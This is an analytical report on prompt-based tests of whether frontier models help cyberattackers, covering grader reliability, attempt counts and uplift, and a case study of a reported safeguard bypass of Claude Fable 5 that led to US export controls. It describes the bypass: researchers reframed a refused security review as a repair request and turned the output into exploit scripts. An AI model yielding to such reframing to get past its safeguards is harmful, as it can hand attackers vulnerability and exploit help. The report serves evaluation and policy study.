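# Prompt-based tests of whether frontier language models help cyberattackers: results, severity and reporting to governments

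## What a prompt-based cyber misuse test measures

A prompt-based cyber misuse test checks whether an AI model, as its developer released it, will help a user with a cyberattack. The models are large language models, which take written requests, or prompts, and return text and computer code. Some also operate software tools. Testers send the model requests it should refuse and judge whether an attacker could use its responses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how one such test led the US government in June 2026 to put export controls on an AI model for the first time. Researchers at Amazon had run the test on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

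An answer can break the developer's rules and still be worthless to an attacker, because it is wrong or because a free tool supplies the same thing. A refusal also shows little if the next attempt gets an answer.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses one. Security staff look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and they often write a small exploit, called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real. Attackers do much the same work for other purposes. Because these skills are dual use, meaning useful to both sides, a model developer cannot simply forbid the whole subject.

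Developers instead surround the model with safeguards, which are measures to stop it from helping with misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the large AI companies, describes several layers: training the model to refuse, limiting access, monitoring use, and running classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. It sometimes blocks harmless text and sometimes lets harmful text through, and the developer decides which kind of mistake to tolerate. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block a wide band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

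A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one unblocks a single task or a few. Testers look for both by red-teaming, which means attacking the system with permission. Elicitation is the broader term for trying to get a model, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to show an ability or give an output that it may not at first.

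### The four steps of a test

Testers first choose which tasks the model ought to refuse, which in cyber work is a matter of judgement. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as fixing a known flaw. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it regards finding easier ones as low risk. Its classifiers still block many requests to find easier flaws, as a safety margin. A tester can therefore get past the classifiers and obtain something that Anthropic never thought dangerous. Anthropic also lets a later version, Fable 5.1, do some vulnerability discovery that it blocked in Fable 5, so an answer that counts as a breach in Fable 5 may be allowed in Fable 5.1.

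Some test sets include harmless or borderline requests, and a high success rate on such requests mostly reflects the choice of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine.

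The opposite mistake is to set a task so hard that the model would fail even without safeguards, and then credit the safeguards for the failure. In the red-teaming described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the model had been blocked rather than that it lacked the ability.

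In a single-turn test, each request stands alone. In a multi-turn test, the tester carries on a conversation, and in an agentic test, the model works through a long task with tools, running commands and reacting to the results. A tester who sends each request only once, in plain words, learns little beyond how the system responds to a careless attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests repeating prompts, combining them with jailbreaks and spreading them over several turns. It also advises red-teamers to attack the system in the form that users will get. However, several of the outside firms that examined Fable 5's defences before release worked mostly on an older model, Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards.

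Grading causes the most trouble. The crudest automatic grader searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The phrase-matching grader counted one method as successful in 96.0% of cases. A second grader, an AI model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted the same method as successful in 2.7%. Part of the difference arose because, on one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely repeated the request.

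The second grader's instructions come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which separates refusal from the quality of the answer. The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and s and c are marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0 and a fully specific, fully convincing answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

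Exploit code can look expert but fail to run, and a grader that only reads it may well pass it. Cyber testers can also run the code. ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks that Anthropic used on the model behind Fable 5, awards marks only when automatic checks confirm that the exploit did what it should.

A phrase-matching grader can also make the opposite error, because it treats any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe, even if the forbidden material follows two lines later. The grader that gives the lower score is not always the better one. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave 62.7% to the method that had scored 96.0% and 2.7%, and zero to another method that the StrongREJECT-style grader gave 37.3%. They point out that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong. Finding out requires someone to label the answers independently.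 *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared graders with human judgements and found that those with a structured procedure, which split the verdict into smaller questions, did consistently better.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage that a faulty grader does. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the measured share is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

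where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Take two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one model, it reports 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, it reports 46%. One model now looks clearly safer, and the whole difference lies in the grader.

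The last step is to compare the answers with what an attacker could get from search engines, public scanning tools, published exploits or other AI models. Amazon's safety framework, as the Frontier Model Forum summarises it, sets its cyber threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Testers can skip this step or make a weak comparison, such as with a search engine alone when rival models are easily available. Unequal effort also distorts the comparison, for example when testers spend a week trying to get answers from one model and ten minutes on its competitors.

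### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Three kinds of study get mixed up in public discussion. A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, a safeguard test measures what it will do with them on, and an uplift study measures whether people do better at a task with the model than without it.

Fable 5 shows the difference between capability and safeguards unusually clearly, because Anthropic supplies the same underlying model to vetted partners, without the cyber safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. In ExploitBench, the model has to build an exploit for each of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos 5 got as far as running code of its own choosing on more than half of them. When Anthropic put Fable 5's safeguards in place, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, a block rate of about 99%. A news report that gave only the capability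 result or only the block rate could mislead readers. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the test does not establish how useful the work before that point would have been to an attacker.

Neither figure involves a human attacker. To study how people perform with a model, researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to work with or without it, and compare their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains how to run such trials. The group without the model usually keeps ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that this comparison is becoming less clear as search engines build AI into their results.

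The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that researchers at RAND, a US research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Anthropic's system card concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. It bases this on the classifiers, which fired consistently on every cyber benchmark and, on most interfaces, passed the flagged requests to Opus 4.8. This is a reasonable inference about the two models, but no human trial supports it.

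Here uplift means the extra success, speed or reach that a model gives an attacker beyond the best tools the attacker already has. For success, the definition becomes a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

Suppose attackers who use a certain model's output succeed 30% of the time. If they would have succeeded 28% of the time with the best alternative, the uplift is 2 percentage points. If they would have succeeded only 5% of the time with the best alternative, the uplift is 25 points. A tester who looks only at the model's output cannot distinguish these cases, because the output is the same in both.

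The chances of success with and without the model have to refer to the same attackers, target and time limit. The time limit matters because a model may cut a month of work to a day without changing the eventual chance of success. The difference between the two chances would then be zero with no deadline, but could be large with a deadline of a week.

The second term also changes as tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have helped attackers a great deal, assuming no other tool could find it, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. Anyone who designs a scale for jailbreak severity or compares tests from different years has to account for this change.

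The industry has not agreed on how much uplift should worry a developer. The Frontier Model Forum observes that its members set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining those words, so each company uses its own judgement.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Researchers usually report jailbreak tests as an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that worked. In many studies it is actually the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, and that figure climbs with persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

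1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%, ten attempts give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and 50 give about 64%. Both 2% and 64% can accurately describe the same jailbreak on the same model, so readers need to know the number of attempts before they can compare either figure with another. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that counted one method as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, but allowed the other only one response. With a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

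The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. Real attackers learn from failures and change their approach, which can raise the true figure above 64%. Developers watch for repeated probing and may cut off the account, which lowers it. Some systems are set to return the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a request doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

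Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 requests, and the model always answers one of them and never the other 49. Trying each request 50 times still gets only one answered, so the success rate stays at 2% instead of rising to 64%. For a given average, differences between requests always make the success rate after repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each request its own "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and finds that much of the risk after release often comes from the requests where that probability is highest.

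Repeating a request makes at least one harmful answer more likely, though unevenly across requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, unchanged and with no jailbreak, to five small open-weight models 10,000 times each. Judged on one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% and never to the rest. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on one answer but reached 63.9% over 10,000, so two models that score the same on one try can differ when requests are repeated. These percentages should not be applied to commercial services, which have external classifiers and account monitoring that the tested models lacked.

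Repeating a request gives the grader more chances to make a mistake, as well as the model. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a model each of their 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak, the phrase-matching grader reported success on every request, and the StrongREJECT-style grader on half.

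Whether a test should count a request as broken after one success in many attempts depends on the attacker. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this measure with a stricter one, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attacker who wants one working exploit, and can test each candidate, needs only one success. An attacker who relies on the model through a long chain of steps, and cannot check each one, needs it to succeed nearly every time. At a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of even two successes in a row is 0.04%.

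Much red-teaming aims to show that a behaviour is possible, not to measure how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof", in which one verified example is enough for the developer to start work on a fix. A report of one success can serve that purpose even if it leaves out the failed attempts before it, but a government cannot tell from such a report whether the next attacker will need one request or ten thousand.

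## Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 seems to have been an existence proof of this kind. The model withheld information in response to one request, then gave Amazon's researchers much of it in response to another. No published account includes the number of attempts or failures. Amazon does not appear to have released its report in the months since, so the available accounts come from people who read it, people who spoke to those involved, and Anthropic.

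### The two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers do, could use Mythos 5.

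Amazon had several interests in this arrangement. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) lists it among Glasswing's first 12 partners and reports that it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business also offered Fable 5 to its customers (AWS, 2026).

Requests to Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, only if they trigger a classifier. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. In those sessions, Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5. Someone who gets a request past the classifiers therefore gets a response from a Mythos-class model rather than a weakened copy of one.

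### What the researchers did

The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded and runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked what she thought of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code containing vulnerabilities that already had CVE numbers, and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves.

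The researchers gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked for repairs instead. The researchers then took a series of manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris does not say how Mythos and Opus responded to the request for a review, which would show how much of Fable 5's refusal came from its extra safeguards.

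People have often discussed a flaw with a CVE number online for months or years, and the corrected code is usually public, so a model may have seen both in training. It cannot have memorised a newly planted flaw, so finding one is better evidence that it can spot a mistake by reading the code. But whoever plants a flaw also decides how well to hide it, and no public account describes how hard these were to find. Finding either kind of flaw doesn't show whether the model would find an undiscovered one in software that people use. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris says that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

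Anthropic says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. GeekWire reports that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the bugs were in at least four programs.

Accounts differ slightly on who wrote the exploit code. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that people could turn the test scripts into a proof of concept in several stages, which suggests that the researchers did part of the work. Anthropic says that the model produced the demonstration. Both may be describing the same file, or the model may have written one demonstration by itself while the researchers assembled the other scripts by hand. If skilled people did the hard part, the model contributed less than the finished script suggests, and an unskilled attacker could not have repeated the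 result.

Amazon's reason for running the test is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a *Politico* source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by thezvi, says that a *WIRED* reporter heard instead that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. The reason matters because it affects what would have counted as a result. If officials asked whether Fable 5 would give out any information usable in a cyberattack, one example was enough to answer yes, and the researchers did not need to find out how useful it would be to an attacker.

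### What each witness had read

Anthropic had the most to lose, because its two newest models were offline while it was preparing to list its shares. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's order, and described the findings as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

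On June 12, Anthropic officials told the administration that the technique did not demonstrate any flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic was calling the technique a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. It also mentioned the exploit demonstration, which its first statement had left out. The later account deserves more trust because Anthropic had seen more evidence, it was admitting things that did not help its case, and the government and Amazon had access to the report and could have contradicted it.

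Moussouris had read the report itself and believed she was the only outside expert who had. Anthropic picked her, which is a reason for some caution, though she told *The Atlantic* that the company is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive security work under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, and had a settled view of such controls.

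None of this gives much reason to doubt her description of the test, which Amazon could easily have corrected. Thezvi, writing a few days later, had seen nobody say that she was lying or mistaken. Her claim that there was no bypass is more open to dispute. She calls the method "Defense Oriented Prompting", a label that appears in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Fable 5 refused to point out the flaws, but after the request was changed, it supplied repairs from which people could work them out. That is a very mild jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word, and Anthropic's later account treats it as one.

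Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Axios reports that Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. He had probably not read the report, since Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed the letter with her had not. The signatories know the subject well, and many of them also depend on such tools for their work.

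Their letter made a broader claim than Amazon's test could support. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes it as saying that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Anthropic disagrees, saying that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. It defends Fable 5 on the grounds that the safeguards keep this advantage away from the public. The two defences of Fable 5 conflict, because whether the safeguards held mattered a good deal only if Anthropic was right about the advantage.

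Morris said the information was "still a long way from dangerous", but GeekWire does not say whether he had read the report.

The alarming accounts came from unnamed sources. Some told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a threat to national security. This may be less serious than it sounds, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Any answer that Fable 5 gives without falling back to Opus 4.8 comes from Mythos in that sense, even a harmless one. Other sources told Axios more specifically that the concern was about Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, and Anthropic confirmed one such case two weeks later. Herrera and Nolan report that administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but no technical evidence for this seems to have become public. The officials were also defending an unprecedented order against a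 company with which the administration was already in dispute.

Amazon could answer most of these questions but has chosen not to. It would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model. When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important purpose of the safeguards was to keep attackers from doing "deep vulnerability research". Work on catalogued and planted flaws does not sound like deep research, but Herzog does not say how she would classify her colleagues' result.

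### Why a repair can help an attacker

Repairing a flaw requires finding it, and the repair shows where it was. Suppose a program accepts a customer's name without checking its length, and a very long name makes it crash. The repair adds a line that limits the length, so anyone who compares the two versions can see what the old one lacked.

To check that the repair works, the programmer writes a short test that submits an overlong name and confirms that the program now rejects it. The same test crashes the old version, so an attacker could use it as the start of an exploit against an unrepaired copy. This is how Moussouris could see the output as everyday defence while the officials saw it as help for attackers.

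How much an attacker gains depends on facts not in the text. If the software's maker has already published a patch, the attacker can find the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, so the model saves some time at most. If nobody else knows about the flaw, the same repair reveals a new vulnerability. The attacker also needs the source code, which in practice means the software is open source or the files were stolen.

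Getting from a crash to control of someone's computer also takes much more work. Mythos worried people largely because it could do that work by itself, combining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. Thezvi argues that an attacker who has to infer the flaw from its repair, and then build the exploit by hand, gains nothing meaningful over using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time. This argument is persuasive for flaws that those models can also find, but weaker for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, because a skilled attacker might be willing to do the remaining work by hand to exploit a flaw that nobody else knew about.

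A classifier that receives only the request and the answer cannot determine who owns the code or whether the owner has already patched it. Moussouris therefore thought any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's later classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, which is roughly what she predicted.

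### The four use categories and the safety margin

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not stop, with examples for each of the four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
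| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, installing patches | Allow, and count most blocks as false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work for everyone. Professionals do such work every day, for example when a company hires them to break into its own network, but only the context distinguishes them from criminals, and Fable 5 cannot verify that context.

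Most of Amazon's output fits the lower half of the table. The request for a security review was low-risk dual use, assuming other models could find the same flaws, and Fable 5 refused it because of the safety margin. The request for repairs was benign because the flaws were already in the public catalogue or, presumably, simple. Each response follows the rules, but together they look inconsistent because the rules depend on the type of work requested, and two types of work can reveal the same information.

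The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build one from a published patch. Its allowance for things that other models can already do covers finding flaws but does not mention exploits. On a plain reading, the classifiers should therefore have blocked this output. Anthropic nevertheless says the whole episode fell within the safety margin and involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

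That description can reasonably be defended, because security teams routinely write small demonstrations of known flaws, and one that only confirms a repair is closer to ordinary testing than to building a weapon. But Anthropic's list does not make this distinction. The list also came out after the dispute, so it is not an independent standard for judging Amazon's result.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier release. According to the open letter that Kahn quotes, the protections were strict enough to become a joke among security people on launch day. A wider margin can also make a bypass less likely to unblock something harmful. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 kinds of request, 50 of them harmful, and its developer widens the margin to block 100 more kinds, all harmless. If a bypass unblocks one of the blocked kinds at random, the chance that it is a harmful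 one falls from a half to a quarter.

Harmless-looking requests at the edge of the margin are probably the easiest to get through, which would make the harmful share of successful bypasses even lower. But attackers aim for whatever is most useful to them, and this could raise the share. Either way, a report that someone has bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, without further details, is weaker evidence of danger than the same report about a model with a narrow margin.

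Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only into the margin of requests that the model refuses as a precaution, or slightly beyond it. On June 30 it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in that class. An outsider who sees the model refuse and then answer cannot tell whether it refused because the request was dangerous or only as a precaution. The officials who received Amazon's report had no detailed public list to check it against.

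Under Anthropic's looser rule for Fable 5.1, which applies to all users, a security review like the one Fable 5 refused is in principle an ordinary request. This supports the company's claim that it never thought this ability very dangerous, but only weakly, because customer complaints would have given it a reason to relax the rule anyway.

### The replay on other models

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's position is its test of whether other models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could, and it names its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

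Every other model that Anthropic tested could also produce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic names Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so the task cannot have needed a model close to the strongest available.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had already said that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without a bypass. An attacker could therefore have found them more easily by asking a competitor's model than by using Fable 5. Moussouris points out that US export controls cannot reach foreign models such as Kimi K2.7, so withdrawing Fable 5 would not have taken away attackers' ability to find these vulnerabilities.

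Anthropic has published the result of the replay but very little about its method. It has not given the prompts, the number of attempts, the number of false alarms or whether it told the models where to look. These details can change the result. If a model lists 50 suspected flaws and only one is real, a tester who knows which one can credit the model with finding it, but an attacker would have to check all 50. Two models can therefore both identify a vulnerability in this sense even if one is far more useful than the other.

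Anthropic ran the replay itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. However, the government and Amazon could easily have checked the claim, since both had Amazon's report and access to GPT-5.5, and neither appears to have disputed it. An error large enough to matter is unlikely, particularly in the exploit demonstration, where eight models from three companies would all have had to fail.

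### From the replay to "no unique uplift"

Anthropic concludes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Readers can take this as a statement about the output in Amazon's report or as a statement about the technique, and the second needs more support. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Amazon's report contains the most useful output that the researchers obtained.
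2. Other models that attackers can use produce the same output.
3. Those models produce it about as cheaply and reliably as Fable 5 does.
4. The technique would give an attacker no greater advantage on other code than it gave on this code.

The first three are enough to show that this output was almost useless to an attacker, but showing the same about the technique requires the fourth.

The report probably contains the researchers' best output. Researchers trying to show a problem have good reason to include their most striking example, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon. The replay supports the claim that other models give the same output, and the support is strong for the exploit demonstration. The claim about cost and reliability has less support because of the missing details, but Fable 5 had its own disadvantages, because its users had to get around a refusal and then do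 several steps by hand.

All three premises depend on comparing Fable 5 with other current models. That is the right comparison for a decision about one model, but it does not settle whether current models as a group make attacks easier than they were two years ago. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. The replay is not evidence against that worry. If anything, the finding that eight other models could write the same exploit supports it.

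The weak point is the step from this code to other code. If every model can find a flaw, a test on that flaw cannot reveal any difference between them. Suppose a body of software contains 100 flaws. All current models find 90 of them, and only a Mythos-class model ever finds the other ten, about half the time. Its overall advantage is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

or five extra flaws in every hundred. A replay that uses only easy flaws measures the first term, which is zero, and would go on giving zero after a thousand repetitions. The five extra flaws are also the ones that an attacker would most want, since defenders with ordinary models could find and patch the other 90.

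The same prompting might have worked on harder code. If Fable 5 treated Amazon's request as ordinary repair work, it might have treated a request about more difficult code the same way, and the full Mythos-class model answers any request that the classifiers let through. The classifiers are supposed to block the discovery of flaws that other models cannot find, but the code itself doesn't show which flaws those are. A classifier can at best guess from signs such as the complexity of the flaw.

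There are also reasons to doubt that the technique would reveal complex flaws. Anthropic's classifiers examine answers as well as requests, so a repair that exposed a complex flaw might have been blocked even if the request was not. Anthropic's rules count repairs as benign only when the flaw is simple or already identified. The high block rate on ExploitBench is weaker evidence, because those runs involved openly writing exploits rather than asking for repairs. Even if the technique did reveal complex flaws, it is not clear that it would also get the model to chain them into an attack, since Amazon's researchers had to do manual work just to get test scripts.

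Thezvi states the government's best case with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape is the worry, even though the bear attacked nobody. Thezvi accepts this reasoning for many AI safety problems but denies that anything went wrong here. The analogy also assumes that a request that gets easy answers past the safeguards will get dangerous ones past them too, which neither Amazon's test nor Anthropic's replay examined.

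Anthropic's reply that the technique reached only routine defensive work covers only the easy code the researchers used, so it does not settle what the technique would produce on harder code. Finding and repairing a flaw that no other model can find would also be defensive work if the code's owner asked for it, but the result would be very valuable to an attacker. The output is harmless because other models can also produce it, and Anthropic has shown this only for the code in Amazon's report.

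An experiment proposed by thezvi could settle the question. Experimenters would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, and give it to people who do not know where the flaw is. Some would use Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, others would use the two older models, and the experimenters would compare how far each group got. A proper version would also have to record time and false leads, and the experimenters would need to warn the software's maker first, since a success would produce a usable exploit.

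The test would also need to include a fair number of flaws. If the technique exposed 5% of the hard ones, a test with 20 hard flaws would have a 36% chance of exposing none, and it would take about 60 to reduce that chance to 5%. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique, so anyone running the test would first need Anthropic to supply Fable 5 with the safeguards it had on June 9.

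## How Amazon's finding led to export controls

The government acted too quickly for anyone to have run such a test first. About a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials about the finding, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. The order and Anthropic's public replies are on record, but most of what is known about the hours before the order comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

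| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass | Unnamed sources, to Herrera and Nolan and other reporters |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
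| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | Anthropic |

### The calls of June 11 and 12

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Two people familiar with Amazon told them that Jassy mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

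GeekWire reports that *The Information* and *The Wall Street Journal* had similar stories, and one source told Reuters much the same, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). The conversation very probably took place, though some of these reporters may have shared sources. Amazon has not confirmed it. A spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details. This statement is consistent with officials having asked about Fable 5 or with Jassy having raised it himself.

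Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them or say what they had found. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of senior White House officials in response, according to The Decoder. Independent discoveries by these companies would have been much stronger evidence than repeated reports of Amazon's finding. However, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, which suggests that the other companies had no new ones to report.

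Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early that day, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. That deadline would have passed at 2:30, nearly three hours before the directive arrived. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which relies on three unnamed officials, describes a day-long effort to persuade the company. Officials may have spent some of those 24 hours in discussions within the government before anyone spoke to Anthropic.

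The two sides also disagree about whether the government objected before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given several warnings of the date and heard no objection. A person close to the company said in a Reuters story that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But an official quoted by Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause releasing its latest models (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official may have meant Friday's request to withdraw the models. "Approved" may also be too strong, because testing under the June 2 executive order was voluntary and the order deliberately avoided a licensing system.

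### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser to the president, gave the fullest account of any named source on the government's side. He wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Dario refused".

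Officials described the same refusal more mildly in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a repost of Cai and Haslett's story. They said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Both descriptions could be accurate, because Amodei had neither agreed to what the officials wanted nor ruled it out.

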